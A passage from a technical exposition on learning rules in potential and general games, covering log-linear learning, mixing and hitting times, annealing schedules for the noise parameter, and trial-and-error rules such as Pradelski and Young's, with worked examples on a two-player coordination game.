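The same pattern holds in larger games. Jaleel and Shamma divide the profiles into nested groups and show that the time to leave a group grows like e^(Hβ), where H is the group's "exit height". For BB, H is 20. They also prove that a group shared by log-linear learning and Metropolis learning never has a larger exit height under Metropolis learning. Moving from one bad action to another is an unlikely mistake in log-linear learning, but Metropolis players can move freely among equally bad actions, which sometimes lets them leave the group.

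### Mixing time

The mixing time is the number of rounds it takes for the distribution of play to come close to the stationary distribution from the worst starting profile. The usual measure of distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of profiles.

In the A/B game at β = 0.5, players who start at BB need about 60,000 rounds to bring the distance to the stationary distribution below 0.25. Players who start at AA are within 0.007 before the first round, because that distribution puts nearly all its probability on AA. The mixing time is measured from the worst starting point, so it is about 60,000 rounds.

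*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) gives an upper bound for every potential game and every β. Apart from smaller factors, the bound grows like e^(βR), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest potential. In the A/B game R is 30, so the bound grows like e^(30β), whereas the true time grows like e^(20β). The bound must also hold for games with traps as deep as R, and the paper gives examples of games that come close to the bound.

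A long mixing time can also be harmless. With the 18 commuters and two roads, Rosenthal's potential depends only on how many drivers take each road, so all 18,564 equilibrium arrangements have the same potential, which is the maximum. At a large β the drivers take very long to visit all of these arrangements, but they only need to reach one. If all 18 start on the main road and one driver at a time chooses the faster road, they reach an equilibrium in about seven rounds. The hitting time, which is the first round in which the players reach any profile in a chosen set, is therefore more relevant here.

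### A bound for general potential games

Maddux and colleagues combine the choice of β and the waiting time in one theorem, which they circulated in 2024; a journal version followed in 2026. The 2024 version assumes N players with A ≥ 4 actions each and a potential scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the allowed shortfall (the paper calls it ε), Δ the gap between the highest potential and the next-highest value, and K the number of profiles within δ/2 of the maximum. If

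β ≥ ln[(A^N − K)(4/δ − 1)/K] / max{δ/2, Δ},

then the expected potential is within δ of the maximum in every round t with

t ≥ (25N²A⁵/16π²) · e^(4β) · [ln ln A^N + ln β + 2 ln(4/δ)].

The first half of the proof shows that the long-run average potential is within δ/2 of the maximum. Any profile more than δ/2 below the maximum is at least max{δ/2, Δ} below it, so its long-run share is at most exp(−β·max{δ/2, Δ}) times the maximiser's. There are fewer than A^N such profiles, and the stated β makes their combined share small enough for the result to hold.

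The second half bounds the time until the distribution is within δ/4 of the stationary one, a gap that lowers the potential by at most another δ/2. It compares the learning process with one in which players choose at random, whose mixing rate is known. The comparison introduces a factor of e^β because some profiles are rare in the long run and a factor of e^(3β) because some switches are rare, which together give the e^(4β) in the formula.

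With two players, four actions each, δ = Δ = 0.1 and a single maximiser, the formula asks for

β = ln(15 × 39)/0.1 ≈ 64.

The number of rounds is then about 650 × e²⁵⁵ × 12.6, or 4 × 10¹¹⁴. The game has only 16 profiles, so the players could try them all in 16 rounds.

Most of that number comes from the proof technique. With R = 1, the older mixing-time bound grows like e^β instead of e^(4β), and using it in the second half of the proof gives around 10³⁰ rounds. Some of the rest comes from the cautious choice of β. Suppose the potential is 1 at one profile, 0.9 at another in which both players act differently, and 0 at the other 14. At β = 64, players who start at the second-best profile need about 10²⁵ rounds to reach the best. At β = 7, they need about 550 rounds, and the long-run average potential is 0.96, above the target of 0.9.

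The formula for β is more usable than the formula for t, which does not apply to the A/B game because it needs four actions. If we divide the game's potential by 30, the gap is 1/3, and δ = 0.1 gives β = 14.3, or 0.48 in the original units. This is higher than necessary, since at β = 0.2 the long-run average potential is within 5% of the maximum, and the wait from BB is 112 rounds instead of about 27,000 at β = 0.48. When a game is small enough to list its profiles, it is better to calculate the stationary distribution and pick the smallest β that is good enough.

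Maddux and colleagues stress that their bound is polynomial in 1/δ, whereas earlier bounds for narrower classes were exponential. This is true for a fixed gap Δ, but the power is about 4/Δ. With a gap of 0.1, halving δ multiplies the bound by 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and adding a player with four actions multiplies it by about 10²⁴. If the gap is below δ/2, the power becomes 8/δ and the bound is again exponential in 1/δ. The theorem proves that a finite time suffices and identifies the gap as a quantity that matters, but the bound is too large to use for planning the length of an experiment.

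The paper's simulations used two players with ten actions each and identical payoffs. One profile had a payoff of 1, another had 1 − Δ, and the rest had random payoffs below that. Averaged over ten random games, the time to reach the target rose more than proportionally as the gap Δ fell from 0.15 to 0.075, and it also rose as the allowed shortfall δ fell from 0.1 to 0.02. Both trends match the direction of the theorem. However, for Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound exceeds 10¹⁶¹ rounds, and the players almost certainly needed far fewer, since a simulation could hardly run that long. The second-best profile in these games is also easy to leave. It has 18 neighbours with random payoffs, and the best of them averages about 0.85, so the first step away typically lowers the payoff by only 0.05.

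### Why no rule is fast in every potential game

A better proof could shrink these bounds, but probably not enough to guarantee a short wait in every game. Suppose each player joins one of two teams and earns the total weight of their links to members of the other team. The potential is the total weight of all links between the teams, and maximising it is the "maximum cut" problem, which is NP-hard. If some simple rule brought players to the potential maximiser quickly in every such game, a computer could simulate them to solve maximum cut quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. The argument also covers rules that use communication, as long as each player's calculations are fast.

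Settling for any pure equilibrium does not always help. According to *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, finding one in a congestion game is PLS-complete, even if delays are linear in the number of users. PLS is the class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Some congestion games have starting profiles from which every sequence of best replies takes a number of steps exponential in the number of players to reach an equilibrium.

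Some rules are slow even in small groups. Fictitious play can need exponential time in potential games. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) uses two-player examples to prove the same for a family of rules in which each player chooses the mixed strategy with the highest score, defined as what the strategy would have earned so far minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions.

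These are worst cases, and many games in practice are easier. If every driver uses exactly one road, and delays never fall as more drivers join, a central computer can find the maximiser quickly. It treats each road as a row of numbered places, where the kth place is assigned the delay c(k), and matches drivers to places so that the sum of the assigned delays is as small as possible. A designer who has such an algorithm and a way to send out the result may not need a learning rule.

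### Interchangeable players

In many games a player's payoff depends only on how many players choose each action, not on which players choose it. There are then far fewer different situations, only 19 for the 18 commuters, one for each possible number of drivers on the main road.

*Dynamics in congestion games* (Shah and Shin, 2010) gives a variant of log-linear learning for this case. Each player revises at a rate inversely proportional to the share of players using the same action, so players need to know how popular their own action is. If 12 drivers are on the main road and 6 on the side road, each main-road driver revises half as often as each side-road driver, and the next driver to revise is equally likely to come from either road. The long-run share of time spent at each split of players across actions is then proportional to e^(βφ), without extra weight for splits that many different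 profiles can produce.

For potentials that change gradually with these numbers, Shah and Shin's bound on the waiting time grows only linearly with N but exponentially with 1/δ. Maddux and colleagues drop the requirement of gradual change and get a bound polynomial in both N and 1/δ for a fixed gap. The power of N is again large, about 60 with two actions and a gap of 0.1. A fixed gap is also a strong assumption here. When many players are interchangeable, moving one of them away from the maximiser usually changes the scaled potential very little, so the gap shrinks as N grows.

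Traps can also occur when players are interchangeable. Suppose everyone in a group plays the A/B game with everyone else and receives the average payoff. To get from all B to all A, about 40% of the group must switch before A becomes the better reply. On the way, the potential falls by 20 for a pair, 47 for a group of 10 and 406 for a group of 100. At large β, the waiting time therefore grows exponentially with group size.

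### Local interaction

Now suppose the same people stand in a circle and each plays only with their two neighbours, again for the average payoff. Starting from all B, one person who switches to A by mistake lowers their own payoff by 20. Each of their neighbours then faces one A and one B, and would earn 35 from A and 30 from B. A can therefore spread around the circle without further mistakes, and the required fall in potential is 20 whether the circle has 10 people or 10,000.

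Ellison (1993) described this effect in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*. Large populations can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium quickly if people interact with a few neighbours, but take extremely long if everyone interacts with everyone. *The spread of innovations in social networks* (Montanari and Saberi, 2010) extended the comparison to general networks. Under log-linear learning with little noise, a better action spreads fast where links are mostly local, as between geographical neighbours, and slowly where the network is well connected with many long-range links. Long-range links help a disease or a rumour spread, but a person adopts a new action only when enough of their neighbours have, and a tight local cluster can provide enough adopters.

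With more noise, the shape of the network matters less. Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, derive bounds that hold for any network of any size, provided that the gain from the new action is large enough and the players' choices are noisy enough. The large group in which everyone plays the A/B game with everyone else shows why. At β = 0.1, a person who faces only B still chooses A 12% of the time. Once 12% play A, it becomes slightly less bad for the others, who then choose it more often, and the share keeps climbing without any rare event until about 94% play A. Doubling β to 0.2 traps the group, because the same process stalls when about 2% play A.

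### Choosing β in practice

The first step is to put payoffs on a known scale, because only β times the payoff difference matters. A natural unit is L, the smallest amount a player loses by leaving the designer's preferred equilibrium. With two actions, a player makes that mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^(βL)). If mistakes are roughly independent, βL must be about 5.1 for all 18 players to be at the equilibrium in 90% of rounds, and about 6.9 for 100 players. Starting with a βL of 50 for safety would only make the players slower to leave other equilibria.

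Designers sometimes strengthen the links between players instead of raising β. Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization*, choose link weights to make a desired equilibrium likely in the long run while keeping the total weight low. If any two players may be linked, equal weights on all links are optimal, and the best weight falls as β rises. Doubling every weight doubles every payoff, which has the same effect as doubling β, so heavier links deepen the traps as much as a larger β would. The paper's objective does not include the waiting time.

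A second option is to start with a small β and raise it, which engineers call annealing. Suppose players in the A/B game start at BB and spend 500 rounds at β = 0.2, then 3,000 at β = 0.3, before continuing at β = 0.5. They enter the last stage at AA with a probability of about 95%. With β = 0.5 from the beginning, that probability would be under 8% after the same 3,500 rounds. The smaller values of β make it easier to move from BB to AA, and the larger β then keeps the players there.

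To guarantee success, β has to rise very slowly. If β = ln(t)/c in round t, the chance of leaving BB in that round is about t^(−20/c). These chances add up to infinity when c is at least 20, so the players are certain to leave BB eventually. With a smaller c, the sum is finite and they may stay at BB forever. In a general game, c must be at least the exit height of the deepest trap. The designer rarely knows this height, but the range R of the potential is always a safe value for c.

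Safe schedules are very slow. With c = 30 in the A/B game, BB's share shrinks like t^(−1/3), so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many rounds. With a potential between 0 and 1 and c = 1, the schedule reaches β = 64 after 6 × 10²⁷ rounds. Practical schedules are much faster, with some risk that play ends at a lesser equilibrium. The players also need a common clock, since they must all use the same β.

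Restarting from random profiles can be even faster. In the A/B game, players who start at random and then play best replies end at AA half the time, usually within a round or two. Ten restarts all miss AA only about once in a thousand times. But somebody has to decide which run was best, and players who compare their own payoffs would pick BB, where they earn 50. Restarts therefore suit a designer who can calculate the potential, for example in a simulation before the robots go into service. They work poorly in large games where few starting profiles lead to the maximiser.

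A run stuck at BB is hard to distinguish from one that has settled at AA. In both, players repeat the same action for thousands of rounds, and no player can gain by switching alone. A steady potential or average payoff therefore does not show that learning has finished. A better test is to compare several runs started from very different profiles, including known equilibria. After 10,000 rounds at β = 0.5, about 80% of the runs started at BB would still be there, while nearly all of those started at AA would be at AA. This difference shows that the starting point still matters. Starting every run at BB would hide the problem, because most of the runs would still be at BB and would therefore agree.

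The designer can also check a run by counting moves between equilibria. At β = 0.5, going from AA to BB and back takes about 6.6 million rounds on average, so the shares measured over one million rounds are a poor guide to the long-run shares. If the players never move between equilibria, the designer can lower β until they do, then raise it again in stages.

When players come and go, the waiting time also has to be short compared with the time between changes. Shah and Shin find a trade-off between how fast the system changes and how close to equilibrium it can stay. With a β that would be ideal for a fixed group, a changing group may always be at an equilibrium that suited players who have since left.

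## Trial-and-error rules for games without a potential

Log-linear learning needs an exact potential to guarantee which equilibrium it selects, and its payoff-only version needs very rare experiments. Trial-and-error rules also use only a player's own payoffs, but they work in many games that have no potential. Each player keeps a baseline action, occasionally tries another, and usually adopts the new action if it gives a higher payoff.

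### Experimenting from a baseline

Marden and colleagues present three rules of this type. The simplest, safe experimentation, is for identical-interest games.

```
Setting: experiment rate ε

In each round, each player does the following.

With probability ε, play an action picked at random.
Otherwise, play the baseline action.
If the payoff is higher than any before:
    make the action just played the new baseline
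```

For any p < 1, if ε is small enough, the players play the profile with the highest common payoff with probability at least p in every sufficiently late round. In every round there is some chance that all the players experiment and choose this profile together, so they eventually play it. They then all see the same record payoff and immediately adopt their parts of the profile as their baselines. No later payoff can exceed the record, so the n players keep these baselines forever and play the profile with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in each round.

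Suppose a designer pays each player in the A/B game the sum of both payoffs, which is 80 at AA, 100 at BB and 40 otherwise. With ε = 10%, each player at AA randomly picks B in 5% of rounds, so both try B together once in 400 rounds on average. After that, they play BB in about 90% of rounds. If 18 players all had to switch in the same round to beat the record, the average wait would be 2.6 × 10²³ rounds.

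Safe experimentation can fail when players' payoffs differ, because a player's record payoff may depend on what the others were doing at the time. In the three-by-three game with actions M, D, U and L, C, R, player 1 can earn 1 at (M, L) and player 2 can then earn 1 at (M, C). No payoff in the game is higher, so neither player adopts a new action after that, and they stay at (M, C), which is not an equilibrium. Simple experimentation avoids this by replacing the record with the most recent baseline payoff.

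```
Setting: experiment rate ε

In each round, each player does the following.

With probability ε, play an action picked at random.
Otherwise, play the baseline action.

If the action differed from the baseline:
    if it paid more than the baseline payoff,
        adopt the action and its payoff as the new baseline
    otherwise, change nothing
If the action was the baseline:
    record the payoff just received as the baseline payoff
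```

In every weakly acyclic game, if ε is small enough, the players are at a pure equilibrium in each sufficiently late round with probability as close to one as desired. When the players are not at an equilibrium, a single experiment can be enough to make progress toward one, but leaving an equilibrium takes at least two experiments, in the same round or in successive rounds. The players therefore spend far more time at equilibria than anywhere else when ε is small.

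The rule escapes the cycle in the three-by-three game because a player accepts any improvement, however small. At (M, C), player 1 is as likely to try U as D. From (U, C), the next successful experiment is equally likely to be player 2 moving to the equilibrium or player 1 moving back to the cycle. Each visit to (M, C) therefore has a one-in-four chance of leading to the equilibrium before the players return to the cycle.

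Simple experimentation favours neither equilibrium in the original A/B game. Players leave AA when both try B in the same round, because each then gets 50 instead of 40. They leave BB when one tries A and the other tries A in the next round. The second player's baseline payoff has by then fallen from 50 to 10, so the 30 from A looks like a gain. From this mismatch, they move to AA half the time and return to BB otherwise. With ε = 1%, players at either equilibrium move to the other about once every 40,000 rounds, so they spend about half their time at each.

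Random errors in payoffs can make a bad experiment look good. Sample experimentation deals with this by comparing averages over long phases.

```
Settings: experiment rate ε, phase length m,
          tolerance δ, inertia ω

During a phase of m rounds, each player
    plays the baseline action with probability 1 − ε
    otherwise plays another action picked at random

At the end of the phase, each player
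    averages the payoffs received from each action
    lists the actions that beat the baseline by at least δ
    if the list is empty, keeps the baseline
    otherwise, keeps it with probability ω,
        or else adopts an action from the list at random
```

Inertia makes it rare for players to change together. At AB, where both players want to switch, exactly one does so after 25.5% of phases when ω = 0.85, and both do after 2.3%. Marden and colleagues prove the same guarantee as for simple experimentation, but allow payoff errors that average to zero. The guarantee requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between two payoffs that a player can receive, a small enough ε, and a large enough m.

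The required phases can be very long. In a version of the Braess simulation with 1,000 vehicles, Marden and colleagues added errors with a variance of 0.1 to the drivers' costs and used phases of 500,000 rounds. The run lasted about 60 phases, or 30 million rounds, equivalent to 82,000 years of daily trips. Even these settings did not meet the theorem's conditions. The tolerance was 0.002, larger than the smallest payoff difference of 0.001, and the drivers experimented in 0.25% of rounds, when the theorem would have required less than one round in 8 million. Most drivers still ended up on the equilibrium route. Simple experimentation also brought most of them there, in 10,000 rounds, although the errors disturbed it more.

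### Adding a mood

Outside weakly acyclic games, players who accept only improvements may never reach an equilibrium if they change actions one at a time. In the earlier game where both players earn 9 at (T, L), such improvements from the four bottom-right profiles only lead around a cycle. Under simple experimentation, the players leave this cycle only if they happen to experiment at the same time.

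*Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) handles games without a potential by giving each player one of four moods: content, hopeful, watchful or discontent. A content player rarely experiments, and keeps a new action if it gives a higher payoff. If the player's payoff falls for two rounds in which they didn't experiment, they become discontent and pick a random action every round until they settle on one.

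One experiment can then make both players discontent. Suppose player 2 moves from (M, C) to (M, R), which raises player 2's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers player 1's from 2 to 1. After two rounds, player 1 becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. If player 1 plays T or B twice in a row, player 2's payoff stays down and player 2 becomes discontent too. Both players now choose at random, so they can reach (T, L) and settle there.

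This is the trial-and-error rule that can keep players at a pure equilibrium in any chosen share of rounds below 100%. With three or more players, Young's proof requires interdependence, which means that at every action profile, any group that leaves out at least one player can change an outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. This condition ensures that discontent can spread to everyone. Every game without payoff ties meets it, as do many games with ties, such as a traffic game in which any driver can move onto a road that someone else is using. A game that splits into separate groups doesn't need to be interdependent as a whole if each group is interdependent on its own.

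### The Pradelski–Young rule

Young's rule gives no clear basis for choosing among equilibria. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, keep its moods but make acceptance depend on payoffs. Each player remembers a mood, a baseline action and a baseline payoff.

| Mood | Action in this round | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Another action with probability ε, otherwise the baseline | After an experiment that gains Δu, adopts it with probability ε^G(Δu); after any other experiment, changes nothing. Without an experiment, becomes hopeful if the payoff rose and watchful if it fell |
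| Hopeful | The baseline | If the payoff is still above the baseline payoff, becomes content and adopts the higher payoff; if equal, becomes content; if below, becomes watchful |
| Watchful | The baseline | If the payoff is still below the baseline payoff, becomes discontent; if equal, becomes content; if above, becomes hopeful |
| Discontent | Any action, picked at random | With probability ε^F(u), becomes content and adopts the action just played and its payoff u; otherwise stays discontent |

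A content player judges an experiment by its gain over the baseline payoff, whereas a discontent player looks only at the payoff an action gives. Pradelski and Young explain the difference by noting that a discontent player tries many actions, so the old baseline becomes less relevant.

F and G decrease linearly as the payoff or the gain rises, so players accept better outcomes more readily. With n players, F must stay between 0 and 1/(2n), and G between 0 and 1/2. These limits make accepting an improvement much more likely than starting an experiment. In Young's rule, the probability that a discontent player settles does not shrink with ε. Pradelski and Young point out that letting it shrink importantly affects which equilibrium the players reach.

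Their main theorem covers interdependent games. If there is a pure equilibrium, every stochastically stable state is a pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff among the pure equilibria. If there is none, the stochastically stable profiles maximise

f × (total payoff) − g × (largest gain from switching alone),

where f and g are the slopes of F and G without their minus signs.

One of their examples has no pure equilibrium:

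| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 24, 23 | 10, 20 |

AA has the highest total payoff, 60, but player 2 can gain 10 by leaving it. At BA the total is 47 and the largest gain from leaving is 6. At BB the total is 30 and the largest gain is 3. The rule selects AA if g/f is below 3.25, BA if it is between 3.25 and 5.67, and BB if it is above 5.67. A designer can therefore choose how much total payoff to give up for stability by setting g/f.

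### Why the rule selects BB in the A/B game

Pradelski and Young's second example is the A/B game, with the functions

F(u) = 0.1 − 0.001u and G(Δu) = 0.5 − 0.01Δu.

At AB, player 2 can raise their payoff from 10 to 40 by trying A. They experiment with probability ε and accept the new action with probability ε^G(30) = ε^0.20, so the move to AA has a resistance of 1.20.

Leaving an equilibrium takes two experiments. If player 1 tries A at BB, player 2's payoff falls to 10 and player 2 becomes watchful. Player 2 becomes content again if player 1 returns to B, but becomes discontent and starts choosing at random if player 1 tries A a second time. If player 2 then plays A for two rounds, player 1 becomes discontent as well.

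| Move | What it takes | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| From AB or BA to AA | An accepted experiment that gains 30 | 1.20 |
| From AB or BA to BB | An accepted experiment that gains 20 | 1.30 |
| From AA or BB to both discontent | Two successive experiments by one player | 2 |
| From both discontent to AA | Both accept 40 | 0.12 |
| From both discontent to BB | Both accept 50 | 0.10 |
| From both discontent to AB or BA | One accepts 30, the other 10 | 0.16 |

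The minimum-resistance tree rooted at BB uses the moves from AB and BA to AA, from AA to the state where both players are discontent, and from that state to BB. Its total resistance is 1.20 + 1.20 + 2 + 0.10 = 4.50. The minimum-resistance tree rooted at AA has a total resistance of 1.20 + 1.20 + 2 + 0.12 = 4.52. BB is therefore the only stochastically stable outcome.

Log-linear learning selects AA because a player loses 30 by leaving it and only 20 by leaving BB. Under this trial-and-error rule, the size of the loss does not affect how hard an equilibrium is to leave, since either one takes two experiments to leave. The outcome depends on where discontent players settle, and they accept a payoff of 50 more readily than one of 40.

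### How strong the preference is

The two trees differ by only 0.02. Ignoring constant factors, the odds of BB against AA are ε^(−0.02) to 1, or about 1.15 to 1 at ε = 0.001. Odds of 10 to 1 would require ε = 10⁻⁵⁰.

Constant factors can outweigh such a small advantage. At ε = 0.001, a discontent player accepts a payoff of 50 with probability 71% and a payoff of 10 with probability 54%, so the players often settle at a mismatch. From there they move to AA about twice as often as to BB, because they accept a gain of 30 with probability 25% and a gain of 20 with probability only 13%. When every way a search can end is included, the players spend about 54% of rounds at AA and 46% at BB. They favour AA at this ε, although BB is selected in the limit, as the theorem states.

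A steeper F strengthens the preference for BB. With two players, F must stay between 0 and 1/4 for payoffs from 10 to 50, so a linear F can fall by at most 0.0625 between 40 and 50. Pradelski and Young also prove a version of the theorem for curved functions, so nearly all of F's decrease can occur between 40 and 50. The table compares these choices, with F as close to its limits as possible and G unchanged.

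| Choice of F | Rough odds of BB against AA at ε = 0.001 | BB's share of equilibrium rounds at ε = 0.001, with constant factors | ε needed for rough odds of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pradelski and Young's example | 1.15 to 1 | 46% | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Steepest straight line | 2.4 to 1 | 48% | 10⁻⁸ |
| Nearly all the drop between 40 and 50 | 32 to 1 | 84% | 0.01 |

Even the steepest straight line leaves BB slightly behind at ε = 0.001. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the players play BB about 74% of the time, but they leave an equilibrium only about once in 10¹⁶ rounds. The curved function does much better, but a designer has to know which payoffs the players need to tell apart in order to choose it.

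Adding players does not raise the limit on the odds. Each of the n players has an F between 0 and 1/(2n), so the sums of F at two equilibria differ by less than 1/2, and the rough odds stay below ε^(−1/2). *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (2012), which applies the rule to radio transmitters, uses F(u) = (0.2/K)(1 − u) for K players. With ten players, two equilibria whose total payoffs differ by 1 again differ in resistance by only 0.02.

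Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, widen the limits. Their F can be nearly 1/n if G is close to zero, which doubles the largest possible difference in resistance. They also change the rule so that a content player who receives the highest possible payoff never experiments. If some profile gives every player that payoff, the players reach such a profile with probability one and stay there, whatever the value of ε. In the A/B game, players who know that 50 is the maximum would settle permanently at BB.

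This is consistent with Babichenko's impossibility theorem, because most games have no profile that gives everyone the highest possible payoff, and in those games players under the improved rule keep experimenting.

### Comparable payoffs

A player's payoffs count for more if they are measured on a larger scale. In Maddux and colleagues' two-player example, the players earn 5 and 2 at AA, for a total of 7, and 1 and 4 at BB, for a total of 5. Tripling player 2's payoffs raises the totals to 11 at AA and 13 at BB, and the rule selects BB, although neither player's preferences have changed. Pradelski and Young acknowledge that their rule implicitly compares payoffs between people.

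Their second theorem gives a weaker guarantee that does not need this comparison. Each player can have their own F and G within the limits, and their own experiment rate as long as all the rates shrink in proportion. If there is a pure equilibrium, the players still select one that is Pareto-undominated among the equilibria, meaning no other equilibrium is better for someone and worse for nobody. This still rules out AA in the A/B game, but it does not determine which equilibrium they select in Maddux and colleagues' example, where each player prefers a different one.

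### Players who depart from the rule

The freedom to choose F also lets a player manipulate the outcome. In the last example, player 2 could triple their payoffs before feeding them into the rule, and so earn 4 at BB instead of 2 at AA. The other player sees only their own payoffs and cannot detect this.

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study such departures under a related rule with two moods, content and discontent, which is designed to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff, whether or not that outcome is an equilibrium. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 0.5 if both cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 0.8 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both players follow the rule, they cooperate in the long run. But a player who switches to a rule designed to exploit the other can earn 0.8 in the long run.

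Shah and Marden prove that this problem affects every payoff-only rule that leads to the highest total payoff in all interdependent games. For any such rule, some player in some game gains by switching to another payoff-only rule. In the proof, the player again transforms their own payoffs, and the others respond exactly as they would if the transformed payoffs were real.

A faulty player can also disrupt learning without trying to gain. Shah and Marden show that if one player always chooses at random, all the others are discontent in every stochastically stable state. Random choices can similarly disturb players under Pradelski and Young's rule, because two disappointing rounds in a row make a content player discontent. A player stuck on one action can break interdependence, because the others may be able to influence someone's payoff only when the stuck player chooses a different action.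 Shah and Marden suggest that robustness may require communication or coordination.

### How discontent spreads

A single player's experiments can make a whole group discontent. When the 18 commuters are at equilibrium, with 12 on the main road and 6 on the side road, and ε is 1%, some driver tries the other road twice in a row about once in 550 rounds. If a main-road driver does this, the side-road drivers have two slow trips and become discontent. The other main-road drivers have two fast trips and raise their baseline payoffs. When the experimenter returns, their payoffs fall below the new baselines, and they can become discontent too.

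Pradelski and Young regard this contagion as a strength because it produces a fast, wide search that can move players out of a poor equilibrium. The search discards a good equilibrium just as readily, and larger groups trigger it more often. Players can reduce false alarms by waiting more than one extra round before they change mood, which Pradelski and Young call a straightforward modification. In Young's version with a payoff tolerance, players ignore small payoff changes. This version leads to approximate equilibria, provided that every group can change some outsider's payoff by more than the tolerance.

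Players would react to noise in their payoffs in the same way, so Taupin and colleagues have them repeat an action for a whole period and compare average payoffs. The players sort these averages into bins and ignore any change to a neighbouring bin. The period length grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but narrower bins need longer periods. The players also cannot distinguish between profiles whose total payoffs are too close.

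### Speed

Pradelski and Young leave the speed of their rule as an open problem. Their proof lets ε go to zero, which makes the waiting time extremely long, and Hart and Mansour's bounds rule out a fast guarantee for all games. They suggest that players who experiment at moderate rates might quickly reach an approximate equilibrium in some classes of games. As support, they cite a result that in large populations playing two-action games, the favoured outcome dominates even when mistakes are common. The A/B calculation shows that this need not hold for two players using their rule, at least with their example functions.

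*Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms* (Gaveau, Le Martret and Assaad, 2017) estimates the speed of trial-and-error rules in a game where players share radio channels. A player earns 1 when alone on a channel and 0 otherwise, and there are at least as many channels as players. Even with three players and three channels, the full Markov chain has 373,248 states, so the paper uses a smaller approximate chain that leaves out unlikely transitions.

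In their numerical results, the average time to reach an arrangement without collisions grows polynomially with both 1/ε and the number of players. Under the related rule with two moods, it grows exponentially with the number of players. The channel game is easy for Pradelski and Young's rule, however, because whenever two players collide, some channel is free and one of them can move there without hurting anybody. Unlike at AA, the players never have to leave a poor equilibrium, so the polynomial estimate does not show how quickly they would find the best equilibrium in a game where they do.

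## Choosing which outcome the rule selects

The outcome that players favour in the long run depends on how often they experiment and how readily they accept what they find. Under log-linear learning, players make a mistake less often the more payoff they would lose by it, which favours the outcome with the highest potential. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, players settle more readily when their payoffs are high, which favours the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

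Designers with other aims can choose other probabilities. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2014) gives a rule that favours the profile with the highest total payoff, even if that profile is not an equilibrium. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) presents a rule that favours the equilibrium whose worst-off player earns the most.

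In the following game, these four rules lead to four different outcomes.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 3, 3 | 8, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 10, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 0, 5 | 8, 5 | 4, 7 |

The pure equilibria are AA, BB and CC. The game has an exact potential, which is 3 at AA, 2 at BB and CC, and 0 elsewhere.

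| What the rule maximises | Rule | Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | Log-linear learning | AA | 3, 3 |
| Total payoff among pure equilibria | Pradelski and Young | BB | 10, 2 |
| Total payoff of any profile | Marden, Young and Pao | CB | 8, 5 |
| Lowest payoff of any player, among equilibria | Wang and Wu | CC | 4, 7 |

CB is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would gain 2 by moving to B and player 2 would gain 2 by moving to C.

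### The highest total payoff

Marden, Young and Pao's rule uses only a player's own actions and payoffs. Each player remembers their last action, its payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent.

```
Settings: ε, and an exponent c no smaller than the number of players
Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1

In each round, each player does the following.

If content:
    with probability ε^c, play another action picked at random
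    otherwise, repeat the last action
If discontent:
    play any action, picked at random

Then look at the payoff u.
If content, and neither the action nor the payoff has changed:
    stay content
Otherwise:
    be content with probability ε^(1−u), or else discontent
```

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can lead away from equilibrium.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
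| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0.9 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0.9, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Defecting always gives a higher payoff, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. But if both are cooperating and content, and player 1 tries defecting, player 2's payoff falls from 0.7 to 0. Player 2 then almost certainly becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. This changes player 1's payoff, so player 1 can also become discontent.

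With c = 2, a given player starts such a disturbance with probability ε² at each of the four profiles, whether or not the experiment raises the player's own payoff. An equilibrium is therefore no harder to leave than any other profile. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, leaving an equilibrium takes two experiments, while leaving a profile where somebody can gain takes only one.

The outcome therefore depends on where discontent players settle. Both must become content in the same round, which at a given profile has probability

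ε^(1−u₁) · ε^(1−u₂) = ε^(2 − total payoff).

The exponent is 0.6 if both players cooperate, 1.1 if one defects and 1.4 if both defect. Mutual cooperation has the smallest exponent, so it is the only stochastically stable outcome. With more players, the exponents add up in the same way if the game is interdependent.

At ε = 0.01, both players cooperate in about 74% of rounds, just one defects in 20% and both defect in 6%. At ε = 0.001, they cooperate in about 93% of rounds, but each content player experiments only once in a million rounds. Larger groups have to experiment less often, because c must be at least the number of players. With 18 players and ε = 0.1, each content player would experiment once in 10¹⁸ rounds.

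Some of these papers call the profile with the highest total payoff "Pareto optimal". The term usually means only that no player can gain without another losing, which is also true when one player defects and earns 0.9 while the other earns nothing.

### Whether self-interested players would follow the rule

A player gains nothing by defecting in every round, because the other player, still following the rule, then mostly defects too. At ε = 0.01, the permanent defector averages about 0.42 a round, compared with 0.62 if both follow the rule.

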